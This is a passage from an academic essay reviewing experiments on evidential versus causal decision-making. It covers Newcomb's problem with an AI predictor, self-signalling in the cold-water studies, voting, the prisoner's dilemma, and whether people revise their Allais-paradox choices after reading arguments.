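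Naito and Shirado also calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 percent. The lower figure applies if the AI predicts one-boxing for everyone, so that each one-boxer receives $3 instead of $4. The higher figure applies if it always predicts two-boxing, so that each receives nothing instead of $1. In both cases, the prediction has no connection with the choice. That was true of these experiments, but a participant who believed the AI could predict their choice could not have known this.

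The third study replaced the boxes with stories and involved no real stakes. In one story, a company has made a final decision about whether to offer you a job, but you do not know what it decided. It chose to offer you the job only if it predicted that you would not interview elsewhere, and you must now decide whether to accept an interview with another firm. The other stories concerned a coupon for mobile data and a choice of freelance tasks. People made the choice corresponding to one-boxing in 26.7 percent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 percent when human experts had, and 10.6 percent when nobody had, so the effect is evidently not specific to AI. The stories introduce motives that are absent from the version with boxes, such as loyalty to an employer, and some participants commented that a human expert was a more appropriate source of predictions.

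### Whether the one-boxers were following the evidence

Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI description moved people from causal toward evidential reasoning. We can check this by working out what EDT recommends at these stakes. With a prize of $3 and a sure $1, EDT recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than (1 + 1/3)/2, or two thirds, of the time, a much higher threshold than in the earlier experiments. The last column shows how confident a causal reasoner must be that her choice determines what is in the box before CDT recommends taking only that box.

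| | Prize ÷ sure sum | Accuracy above which EDT one-boxes | Suspicion above which CDT one-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Shafir and Tversky | 12.5 | 54% | 8% |
| Naito and Shirado | 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In the second study, participants estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made if they played 100 times, starting fresh each time. They did this before they learned what was in the box. The average estimate was 62.1 percent without the chatbot and 62.9 percent with it, compared with about 50 percent for the random device. At 62 percent, the evidential values are:

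- V(one box) = 0.62 × $3 = $1.86
- V(two boxes) = $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

So EDT advises a participant with the average estimate to take both boxes. Participants who took one box were either more confident than average in the AI or not following EDT. The first explanation implies that one-boxers gave higher estimates than two-boxers, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference in the two groups' estimates (p = 0.080 without the chatbot and 0.634 with it).

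People's average estimate of the AI's accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 40 people in 100 thought the AI was right 80 percent of the time, and the other 60 thought it was no better than a coin toss. The average would be 62 percent, but EDT would recommend one box only to the first 40. If everyone followed EDT, one-boxers would have averaged 80 percent and two-boxers 50, a difference that Naito and Shirado would almost certainly have detected. They could have missed smaller differences, especially since people are not very good at putting numbers on such beliefs.

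Another limitation is that participants were asked to estimate the AI's accuracy only for the choice they had made, while EDT's recommendation depends on its accuracy for both choices. At these stakes, EDT recommends taking one box when the two accuracy rates add up to more than 4/3. Someone who thought the AI correctly predicted 62 percent of one-boxers and 75 percent of two-boxers should therefore take one box, according to EDT. We can't tell from Naito and Shirado's data how many participants thought this.

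The results can also be read more favorably to the evidential interpretation. People do not always choose the option they value most, and they err more often when the options are close in value. Under EDT, one-boxing costs $1 when a random device fills the box but only 28 cents when the AI is right 62 percent of the time. Under CDT, it costs $1 in both cases, as long as people are sure that they have no influence. If people gave some weight to the correlation and chose somewhat erratically, we would expect more one-boxing under the AI description but no majority for it, which is roughly what happened. But then people with higher estimates should also have taken one box more often, and there is little sign that they did.

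A causal reasoner who suspects that her choice influences the contents would also have too little reason to take one box. Suppose she thinks the AI is certain to be right if her choice determines the contents and is otherwise right half the time. An overall accuracy of 62 percent then implies a 24 percent chance of influence, less than the 33 percent she would need to take one box. On these assumptions, she and a follower of EDT have the same threshold, so changing the stakes would not distinguish them.

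Naito and Shirado find that people who took more risks and people who knew more about AI were more likely to take one box. A taste for risk does little to lower the required accuracy, which falls only to about 66 percent even for someone to whom $4 is worth eight times as much as $1, if the value of other sums follows the same curve. The link with knowledge of AI counts against the idea that one-boxers were simply naive about the technology. General attitudes to AI and beliefs about free will had no detectable relationship with people's choices.

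### When the predictions fail

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. One-boxing stayed steady in the first group and declined in the second, but 30.6 percent of the second group still took one box in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3 percent who one-boxed with a random device in the second study, and conclude that the AI's influence persisted through five failed predictions in a row.

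This is a little too strong. The AI failed only when a participant took one box, so anyone who took both boxes in some of the earlier rounds had seen it predict correctly. People also made their last choice after four rounds of feedback, not five. Nobody played five rounds with a random device, so the comparison is between a repeated game and a single choice by different people. The finding is still striking for those who took one box every time, because they found it empty four times and then left the sure dollar behind again.

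Persistence is easier to understand in the other group. A participant who always took one box saw the AI predict her choice correctly every round, collected $3 each time, and never learned that the box would have been full whatever she chose.

Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its predictions never changed. People who found Box B empty learned to take both boxes, which was what the AI had predicted. An observer who saw only its accuracy might have concluded that the AI was learning.

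### Competing explanations

Belief in backward causation could explain much of the one-boxing in the earliest study, which did not rule it out. This explanation is less convincing for Naito and Shirado's participants, who had read that their choice could not change the contents. Some may not have believed this, but only serious doubt would have justified giving up a third of the possible prize.

Greene and colleagues prefer the explanation that people follow a tacit rule of thumb and treat a very strong correlation as causal. This fits the difference between their two experiments, if the added questions made people stop and notice that the money was already there or not. It fits the later studies less well. If people follow the rule, more of them should take one box when a machine has made two million correct predictions than when they expect an AI to be right 62 percent of the time. Instead,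 34 percent took one box with the machine and 42 to 45 percent did with the AI, where the relative prize was far smaller. The experiments differ in too many ways for this comparison to refute the rule.

Quasi-magical thinking is harder to test because the hypothesis doesn't specify when it should occur. It is compatible both with one-boxers denying that they have any influence and with a weak correlation. The best evidence for something like it may be the people who took only Box B when a random device had determined its contents, since no theory endorses their choice, but inattention would explain that choice equally well. If Shafir and Tversky are right that people fail to consider the possible cases one by one, leading them through the cases should reduce one-boxing. Greene and colleagues' four questions may have done this, though their own explanation implies the same result.

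Naito and Shirado call their explanation predictive binding. A participant anticipates what she will do, supposes that the AI has foreseen it, and then treats her actual choice as tied to the one she anticipated. If she expects to take one box, that box seems full, and switching to two at the last moment no longer seems to offer an extra dollar. A participant who takes both boxes may trust the AI just as much but see her final choice as independent of the one she anticipated. This would explain why the two groups gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy.

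The evidence for this ingenious explanation is thin. Naito and Shirado fitted a statistical model in which each person treats the anticipated and actual choices as either tied or independent. The estimated probability of treating them as tied was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device. The ranges of uncertainty overlap widely, and the model gives only an 82.6 percent probability that the AI figure is higher, which Naito and Shirado acknowledge is not decisive. Their formula for people who tie the two choices together has the same two-thirds threshold as EDT, so a participant with the average estimate should take both boxes even if she is fully "bound".

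A larger prize would make the next experiment more informative. With $10 in Box B instead of $3, the threshold falls to 55 percent, so a participant who follows EDT and thinks the AI is right 62 percent of the time should switch to taking one box. If the share of one-boxers hardly moved, it would be hard to argue that participants were weighing the evidence. If it rose sharply, the experimenter would still have to ask participants whether they thought their choice could affect what was in the box.

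## Experiments on cooperation, voting and self-deception

Newcomb's problem depends on a strange story, and some people may choose as they do because they don't quite believe it. More familiar choices can have the same structure. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, retell an example about Calvinists, who believed that God had decided at the beginning of time whom to save. They thought that good works could not change that decision, but that a life of piety and hard work was a sign of having been chosen. Max Weber thought that millions of believers worked hard for this reason, and that capitalism therefore grew faster in Protestant countries.

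If Weber was right, these believers used diagnostic reasoning, which means choosing an act because it is a sign of a good state, not because it causes that state. Only EDT counts what an act indicates as a reason to choose it, so psychologists who look for diagnostic reasoning in everyday settings are in effect also looking for evidential choice.

### Cold water and the healthy heart

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested 38 undergraduates. Each student first held a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became too much. An experimenter then told them that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens their lives, and that exercise reveals it by changing how well they tolerate cold. Some students were told that a bad heart raises tolerance, and others that it lowers it. After a minute on an exercise bike, they put their arms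 back in the water. Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told indicated a good heart.

Keeping an arm in cold water does not repair a heart, so CDT gives no reason to shift. The tickle defence applies again here, so EDT gives no reason either to a student who understands her own motives. EDT seems to give her one because the "right" result would be good news, but the result is informative only if it measures how her body reacts to cold. If she knows that she is keeping her arm in the water to get a good result, she also knows that the result is weak evidence about her heart.

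Some of the students were in this position. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) report in *Self-deception as self-signalling* that a significant minority admitted in the debriefing that they had tried to influence the test, and that these students were pessimistic about their hearts. They had produced the good sign but did not believe it. For the others, the trick may have worked only because they didn't notice they were doing it.

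Expectations can change how much something hurts, which may also explain some of the shift. A student who took it for granted that her heart was healthy would have expected the water to feel more bearable the second time, or less, depending on what she had heard. Her tolerance could then have changed without her choosing anything for its value as news.

### Self-signalling

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain the cold-water result with a model that Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec introduced in 1995. A person has a hidden trait θ, such as a type of heart, which she cares about but can't observe directly. Slightly simplified, the value to her of an action x is

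V(x) = u(x) + λ × Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x)

Here u(x) is the value of the action itself (mostly discomfort), v(θ) is how good or bad she would feel on learning that she has trait θ, and λ is the weight she puts on that feeling.

The sum has the same form as the evidential value of an act, so the model resembles EDT with an adjustable weight. But people can fit the model without being evidentialists, because relief is a real effect of the action. If someone keeps her arm in the water so that she will feel reassured this evening, her choice is consistent with CDT. She would be choosing evidentially only if she kept it there for the sake of the long life itself.

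The model also needs a rule for what people infer from their own actions. Under the "face-value" rule, they ignore their motive for seeking good news and believe whatever the action seems to show. Under the "rational" rule, they know about the motive and discount the evidence accordingly, but the motive remains. For example, a doctoral student who has made no progress for years may hardly believe herself when she announces that she will finish her dissertation on time, but she would fully believe an announcement that she won't. She therefore keeps saying that she will, to avoid the bad news.

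To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 85 students at Princeton 100 Korean characters and asked whether each looked more "male" or "female". The correct answer was whatever most earlier participants had said. The students then went through the characters again in a new order, guessing the sex of each one before it appeared and classifying it once they saw it. Each correct guess or classification earned two cents. The top three performers also received a $40 bonus each, awarded for accurate classifications in one group and for accurate guesses in the other.

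Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she had earlier called female. If she now calls it male, her guess will feel like a success. But the answer key is fixed, so changing her classification can't make the guess correct, and she will probably lose two cents. The table shows how often students changed their earlier classification, as a share of all trials.

| | Changed it to agree with the guess | Changed it to disagree with the guess | Difference |
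|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Bonus for guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

If the changes were just inconsistency, the first two columns should be about equal. Pressing the "male" key might make the next character look more male without any self-deception, but that would happen in both groups. The difference was more than twice as large in the group where a correct guess was worth more. Attention could still explain part of this, because students with a bonus for classifying well had a reason to look harder at the characters and may have been less swayed by the key they had just pressed.

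In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), the philosopher Alfred Mele argues against modeling self-deception on one person deceiving another, and prefers a simpler account. On his reading of the cold-water study, the wish for a long life led students both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't trying. They need not have intended to deceive themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this account attributes a lot to a mere bias, which would have to produce the evidence as well as misread it. On either account, the students who fooled themselves did not knowingly pick an act because it was good news.

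### Choice as intervention

In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Steven Sloman and York Hagmayer (2006) hold that people normally reason about their choices in a way that rules out diagnostic reasoning. Suppose that dog owners are healthier than other people, but only because healthy people feel up to keeping a dog. If you learn that a stranger has bought a dog, you should think it a little more likely that she is healthy. But if you buy one because you read this statistic, you learn nothing about your health, because your decision replaced the usual cause of dog ownership. Sloman and Hagmayer call such a decision an intervention, and point out that an event set by an intervention is not a sign of its normal causes. They suggest that people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model of their situation.

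In 2009, Hagmayer and Sloman reported four experiments that supported this account in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*. In the first two, participants' choices followed the causal structure of the scenario they read. CDT prescribes choosing this way, and the result fits Ninan's observation about one-boxers who would still smoke in the lesion case.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that people simply act on whatever correlations they hear about. They are less useful for distinguishing CDT from EDT, because the tickle defence implies that an evidentialist who knows why she is buying the dog would also ignore the statistic. An experiment that distinguishes the theories needs a case where the choice is still evidence of the hidden state after the chooser has taken her own reasons into account.

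If people see their choices as interventions, it is puzzling that they shifted their tolerance in the cold water. Perhaps they did not see this as a choice. How long you can bear pain depends partly on your body and partly on your will, and it is hard to say how much on each. *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) proposes that people divide their belief between two explanations of what they did, that they chose it freely or that factors outside their control produced it, and then lean toward the more flattering explanation.

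In their first experiment, the researchers told women that pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. The women's tolerance changed in the favorable direction, but the effort they reported changed in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where participants searched for hidden pictures and were told that their performance was a sign of self-control.

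The denial matters because if a woman admitted that she had tried harder, her endurance would be a sign of effort rather than good skin. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, had already argued from four dot-tracking experiments that people can deceive themselves in this way only when the situation is vague enough to give them some leeway. Choosing one box or two gives them hardly any, because nobody can take one box by accident or wonder afterward whether the choice was involuntary. Self-deception of this kind is therefore a poor explanation of one-boxing, even though both look like diagnostic reasoning.

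### Voting as a sign that others will vote

A voter in a large election has almost no chance of changing the result, but her decision may be a sign of what people like her will do. In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates about an imaginary election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of graduate-student notes, gives the details. Two parties had 4 million supporters each, and there were 4 million independents. Some students read that supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out at a higher rate would win.

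More students said they would vote in the second version, although a single vote has the same effect in both. A student's own vote is a sign that their party will win only in the second version. In the first, whatever the vote suggests about turnout applies equally to the other party.

The evidential reason for voting can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that you know as much about your fellow supporters' turnout as you would from surveying 999 of them. Your own decision is like one more response, so voting instead of abstaining should raise your estimate of their turnout by a tenth of a percentage point. Among 4 million supporters, that is 4,000 more expected votes, of which a causalist counts only your own.

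It is less clear that the students reasoned like this. According to Wikisum, those who read that turnout would decide the election were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. If they believed that, CDT would also recommend voting, and their mistake was about what their decision could cause. The students also only said what they would do in a made-up country, and saying "I would vote" takes no effort.

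Dhami and al-Nowaihi cite later experiments by Robert Grafstein and by Koudenburg and colleagues in support of the same effect. They also treat voters' forecasts as evidence of diagnostic reasoning. In 1980, 87 percent of Carter's voters and 80 percent of Reagan's expected their own candidate to win. But wishful thinking would explain these figures just as well. The figures also compare supporters of different candidates, while the evidential argument for voting concerns the difference between supporters who vote and those who stay at home. Voters could also see when their side was far behind, since only 29 percent of Mondale's voters expected him to beat Reagan in 1984.

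### A prisoner's dilemma with an unknown move

The most suggestive evidence for evidential choice comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In an experiment reported in the same 1992 paper as their Newcomb experiment, Shafir and Tversky had 80 students play a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* says that students were sometimes told they had been randomly selected for a bonus and could see the opponent's move before choosing their own. Shafir and Tversky could therefore compare the same students' choices in three conditions.

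Students cooperated in 3 percent of games when they knew the other player had defected, in 16 percent when they knew the other player had cooperated, and in 37 percent when they did not know. *Eristic reasoning* also reports the 37 percent figure.

EDT explains this pattern rather well. While you don't know the other player's move, your cooperation is evidence that someone who thinks like you is cooperating too. Once you know the move, your own choice gives you no further evidence about it, and defecting earns you more. Ordinary kindness does not explain the pattern, because people who want to repay cooperation should cooperate most when they know they have received it.

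*Thinking through uncertainty* instead presents the result as a violation of Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose an act whether or not some event has happened, you should also choose it when you don't know whether the event has happened. An evidentialist will answer that the principle holds only when the act is not evidence about the event. Gardner's readers wanted to restrict dominance reasoning in the same way.

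The effect is also less robust than it appears from the original figures. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven other sets of results, given here as rates of cooperation.

| | Other defected | Other cooperated | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Seven other data sets, average | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Seven other data sets, range | 10–27% | 13–33% | 13–40% |

Cooperation was highest when the other player's move was unknown in only four of the seven. On average, cooperation was 5 percentage points higher when the move was unknown than when players knew the other had cooperated, compared with 21 points in the original. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 people. If the groups were that small, two people choosing differently would change a group's cooperation rate by about 7 points, so the differences among the seven may be mostly noise.

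Several explanations compete with the evidential one. Shafir and Tversky attributed the extra cooperation, like one-boxing, to a failure to think through the possibilities. *Eristic reasoning* adds that giving up on thinking about the consequences may relieve uncertainty. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) describes another theory, "equate-to-differentiate", on which uncertainty makes people attend less to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in their opponent's. All of these explanations, including the evidential one, predict extra cooperation when the opponent's move is unknown, but only the evidential one requires that cooperation to depend on how similar the players think they are.

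### Expecting others to choose as you do

Psychologists use the term "social projection" for the tendency to expect others to act as we do. Dhami and al-Nowaihi describe a well-known example from 1977, in which Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 63.5 percent of their peers would also agree, while those who refused thought only 23.3 percent would agree.

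Dhami and al-Nowaihi say that these beliefs cannot be consistent. But the two groups had different evidence, because each student knew the decision of one member of the student body, their own. If you began by thinking that every share of students agreeing, from none to all, was equally likely, then you should expect about two thirds of the others to agree if you would agree yourself, and about one third if you would refuse. That gap of 33 points is close to the 40 that Ross found. Students do know something about their peers, so their gap was probably too wide, but some gap is reasonable.

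Dhami and al-Nowaihi report that cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma put the chance of another player cooperating at between 0.6 and 0.7, and defectors put the chance of another player defecting in the same range. CDT allows these beliefs, but it differs from evidential decision theory on how to act on them. A causalist who finds herself inclined to cooperate may conclude that others are too, but according to CDT she should still defect.

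EDT recommends cooperating only if the match is close enough. In the version of the game that Dhami and al-Nowaihi use, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets x, which is more than 2, and the lone cooperator gets nothing. If the other player will match your choice with probability r, then

V(cooperate) = 2r

V(defect) = r + (1 − r) × x

and EDT recommends cooperating when r > x / (1 + x). With x = 3, the threshold is 75 percent. Someone who thinks the chance of a match is 65 percent should defect, since defecting is worth 1.7 and cooperating only 1.3. Even when the temptation is barely above 2, the threshold is two thirds. Expectations of 60 to 70 percent would often be too weak to justify cooperation in this game, though they could be enough in games with other payoffs.

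In *Perceptions of Self and Other*, Joachim Krueger and Melissa Acevedo found that players who project more of their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate. This fits the idea that projection leads to cooperation, but it has another explanation. Many people are willing to cooperate if others do. A friendly person who projects her friendliness will expect others to cooperate and will do the same, without treating her own choice as evidence of anything.

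Dhami and al-Nowaihi argue that a concern for fairness is too weak to explain the cooperation rates of around 50 percent often found in experiments. They use a standard model in which β is how much a person dislikes each unit of her lead over the other player. By their calculation, with x = 3, she would need a β above 0.67 to cooperate with a cooperator, and 90 percent of people in one set of estimates had 0.60 or less. However, their formula includes only half of her lead. In the usual two-player version, her utility is 3 − 3β if she defects and 2 if she cooperates, so a β above 0.33 is enough. In the later estimates they cite, 40 percent of people have a β of 0.60. Fairness could therefore explain much of the cooperation, as long as these people expect their partners to cooperate.

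Who the partner is also matters. Krueger (2008) writes that most people strongly expect members of their own groups to act as they do, but are fairly agnostic about outsiders. According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi, Acevedo and Krueger found in 2005 that people used evidential reasoning when dealing with other people but not with something nonhuman. An evidentialist who thought that only people were likely to reason as she does would make the same distinction, but so would someone who is simply kinder to people than to machines.

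### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations agree about many of the results so far, and differ in when they expect diagnostic behavior to stop.

| Explanation | Diagnostic behavior should be strongest when | It should fade when |
|---|---|---|
| Self-signalling | People care about a hidden trait and can't observe it | The act no longer changes how they feel about themselves |
| Social projection | The other player seems similar | The other player is an outsider or has already revealed a move |
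| Quasi-magical thinking | The outcome is still unknown | The outcome is known |
| Intervention reasoning | People can tell themselves that they didn't choose the act | They clearly see the act as their own choice |

Intervention reasoning and social projection make conflicting predictions about the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating is clearly a deliberate act, so people who treat it as an intervention should not infer anything from it about their partners. Yet cooperators and defectors expect different things of others. People may infer what others are like from their own inclinations before they choose, and then treat the choice itself as free, which would reconcile the two accounts.

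The volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person must give something up to provide a benefit to everyone, could test this. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) points out that people should ideally do the opposite of what they expect others to do, since there is no need to volunteer if someone else will. People who form an expectation first and then choose the best response to it should show this pattern, whereas people who project their own choice onto others should expect others to choose as they do.

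None of these results shows people following EDT as a principle. In the cold-water study, those who knew what they were doing no longer believed the good news, which suggests that the behavior depends on overlooking evidence that someone following EDT would use. The voters may have thought they had real influence. The cooperation experiments come closer, but fairness or a failure to think the game through could plausibly explain them too. Dhami and al-Nowaihi, who favor an evidential account of cooperation, call such reasoning a heuristic or bias. They cite Krueger's findings that people reason this way without being aware of it, even when their minds are busy, and that stopping takes considerable effort.

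People may follow EDT without being aware of it, just as they can follow a rule of grammar without being able to state it. Better evidence would be cooperation that depends on the strength of the correlation in the way EDT requires. Changing the payoffs is a weak test, because a larger temptation raises both the evidential threshold, x / (1 + x), and the β that a fair-minded player needs, 1 − 2/x. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* nevertheless treats the fact that cooperation varies with the payoffs as evidence for projection.

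An experimenter could instead keep the payoffs fixed at x = 3 and tell players that half of all participants cooperate, while varying how often partners make the same choice. If partners match 80 percent of the time, EDT recommends cooperating, with an expected payoff of 1.6 against 1.4 for defecting. If they match 60 percent of the time, it recommends defecting (1.8 against 1.2 for cooperating). A player who is equally kind to everyone has no reason to respond to the match rate. A player who cooperates only with cooperators might respond, because at the higher rate she can infer more about her partner from her own leaning. The experimenter should therefore also ask players what they expected of their partners before they chose.

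## Whether people change their choices when shown the arguments

Someone who takes one box a minute after first hearing of Newcomb's problem may never have considered the case for taking both. Her choice might be better evidence if she had read the arguments on each side and still stood by it. Savage reconsidered his own choices in this way when he found that they broke a principle he defended. Researchers have since asked many participants to do the same, but nearly always with lotteries like Allais's rather than Newcomb's problem.

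### Savage's second thoughts

In a common version of Allais's problem, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You first choose between gambles A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

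Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain. They also choose D, because a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, explains why these choices conflict. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both gambles. The last column of the table shows this change, and in that column both gambles in a pair pay the same. In the other two columns, A is identical to C, and B to D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, you should ignore the last column and choose either A and C or B and D.

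The conflict also shows up in the formula for expected utility. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1), and so 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5)

Someone who prefers D to C must have 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), which is the opposite.

Savage had chosen A and D. When he set out the gambles by ticket number, he still preferred A to B, and concluded that he should prefer C to D as well. He wrote that in changing his mind he had "corrected an error".

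Allais thought there was no error to correct. People may choose A and D to avoid regret. If you choose B and draw ticket 1, you have given up a certain million, whereas if you choose D and win nothing, you probably would have won nothing anyway. If regret counts as part of the outcome, winning nothing is worse under B than under D, and the two choices no longer conflict.

EDT and CDT agree about these gambles because your choice neither affects which ticket you draw nor gives you evidence about it, so P(S | A) equals P(S). Anyone who chooses A and D for the money alone violates both theories. Experiments with Allais's problem therefore bear on Newcomb's problem only by analogy. They can show whether people change their choices when given arguments, and whether they move toward a principle that both sides accept for lotteries.

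### Reading the case against one's own choice

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes several early attempts to test people's considered choices. In 1968, MacCrimmon gave people problems designed to make them violate principles of rational choice, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. People in such experiments often changed their choices to follow the principles, though MacCrimmon's results were more mixed for the principle behind Allais's problem. But participants may find it hard to disagree with an expert who has just explained their mistake in person.

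In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants written arguments against the choices they had made. Those who had obeyed the sure-thing principle read an argument for Allais's choices, and those who had violated it read Savage's argument for obeying it. They then chose again. Violations were still the most common pattern, and participants found Allais's argument at least as convincing as Savage's. But the study had only 29 participants, and the gambles were imaginary.

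Mongin (2017) describes a short series of papers from the 1970s that drew out people's reasons in order to reach conclusions about what is rational. He calls this a forgotten line of research and recommends it to decision theorists today.

In a study published in 2024, Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real money. The amounts were much smaller than Allais's, and participants earned about €13 on average.

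| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched as the argument recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| Obeyed the principle | Allais's | 87 | 31 (36%) |

Another two people went from obeying the principle to violating it in the direction opposite to Allais's. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 87 people obeying the principle before the arguments and 86 after. But the violations became much more uniform. At first they were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite pattern, which nobody has a good argument for. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators showed Allais's pattern.

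Allais's and Savage's arguments look about equally persuasive on Humphrey and Kruse's numbers, although they concluded that Allais's was more persuasive. They based this on 31 people moving from obeying the principle to Allais's choices and only 16 moving the other way. But far more people obeyed the principle at the start, and Allais's argument persuaded 36 percent of them. The figures imply that between 33 and 42 people started with Allais's choices, so Savage's argument persuaded 38 to 48 percent of that group.

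An experimenter who had presented only Savage's argument would have reported that half of the violators recognized their mistake, while one who had presented only Allais's would have reported that a third of the others recognized that the principle was wrong. Students' choices after a lecture are hard to use as evidence for the same reason. If a lecturer spends an hour on dominance reasoning and most of the class then takes both boxes, the lecturer has learned little about which choice the students would make after considering the arguments for each.

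Participants may also have switched just to please the experimenter. The two arguments had somewhat different success rates, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. In a separate experiment, Kruse found that people were no more likely to switch after reading one argument than after reading both. If they had just been following advice, contradictory advice should have made them less likely to switch.

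### Endorsing a principle and then breaking it

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that a choice is irrational for a person if she would want to change it once she understood which principle it breaks. Nielsen and Rehbeck designed an experiment that let participants make such changes. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, diagrams of six general principles. For each one, participants could let the principle make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. Participants then chose between lotteries likely to provoke violations of these principles. Finally, they saw each conflict between a principle they had endorsed and a choice they had made, and could change the choice, drop the principle, do both or do neither.

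Participants endorsed the principles about 85 percent of the time and deliberately absurd versions only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not just agreeing with whatever they saw. One absurd version said that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should choose C over A. Yet people who had endorsed a genuine principle broke it about as often as people who had not endorsed it.

When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices much more often than they dropped a principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The table shows the overall result and the results for two principles closely related to Allais's problem. Under "branch independence", replacing a prize shared by two lotteries with another shared prize should not change which lottery you prefer, so choosing A and D violates this principle. Under "independence",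 if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a third. The online rows come from a follow-up with 500 people.

| Principle in conflict with the choice | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the principle | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Branch independence, laboratory | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
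| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Absurd version of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The last two rows show that people who had endorsed the absurd version changed their choices to fit it about as often as people who had endorsed the real one. Only 25 percent of participants endorsed the absurd version, compared with 75 percent for the real one, and they may also have been more confused. Still, a change of choice in this experiment may show only that someone wants to be consistent with what she said earlier.

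Later studies give further reason for caution. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six principles. One is transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The other is that someone who picks A from a menu of three should still pick A when one of the other options is removed. They found no such evidence for independence or branch independence, and suggest that people may not recognize violations of more demanding principles even when prompted.

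Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design. They left out the absurd principles, whose presence may have made the real ones look better by comparison, and let participants revise every choice, including those that broke no principle. They also laid out the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. The first has better odds, but it pays nothing in the circumstances where the second pays €30, so someone who hates regret might prefer the second.

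With this design, nearly 70 percent of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify were intentional, meaning that people kept their choice and rejected the principle. They could classify only about half of the participants, and 52 percent of those intentionally violated at least one principle. The layout probably contributed to this, since it showed people a reason to break the principles, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's diagrams left such reasons out. Whether people keep a choice after reflection seems to depend on what the experimenter helps them consider.

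Most researchers think it irrational to judge a treatment differently when a doctor describes it as having an 85 percent survival rate instead of a 15 percent death rate. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants often see nothing unreasonable in this, and that arguments for and against treating the two descriptions alike have little effect on their views.

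### Whether abler reasoners choose differently

Slovic and Tversky's experiment relied on the assumption that if a principle is correct, people who understand it better should be more willing to accept it. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West named this the understanding/acceptance principle and saw two ways to use it. Experimenters can give people arguments to improve their understanding, or they can look at whether people who already reason well tend to give a certain answer.

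In two studies, with about 180 and 530 students, Stanovich and West compared answers to a range of reasoning problems with scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. On all eight kinds of problem, students with higher SAT scores were more likely to give the answer that psychologists considered correct, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.47. Stanovich and West took this as support for those answers, because scores on different tests of ability are almost always positively correlated. If psychologists had the wrong answer to a problem, students with higher SAT scores should have been less likely to give it.

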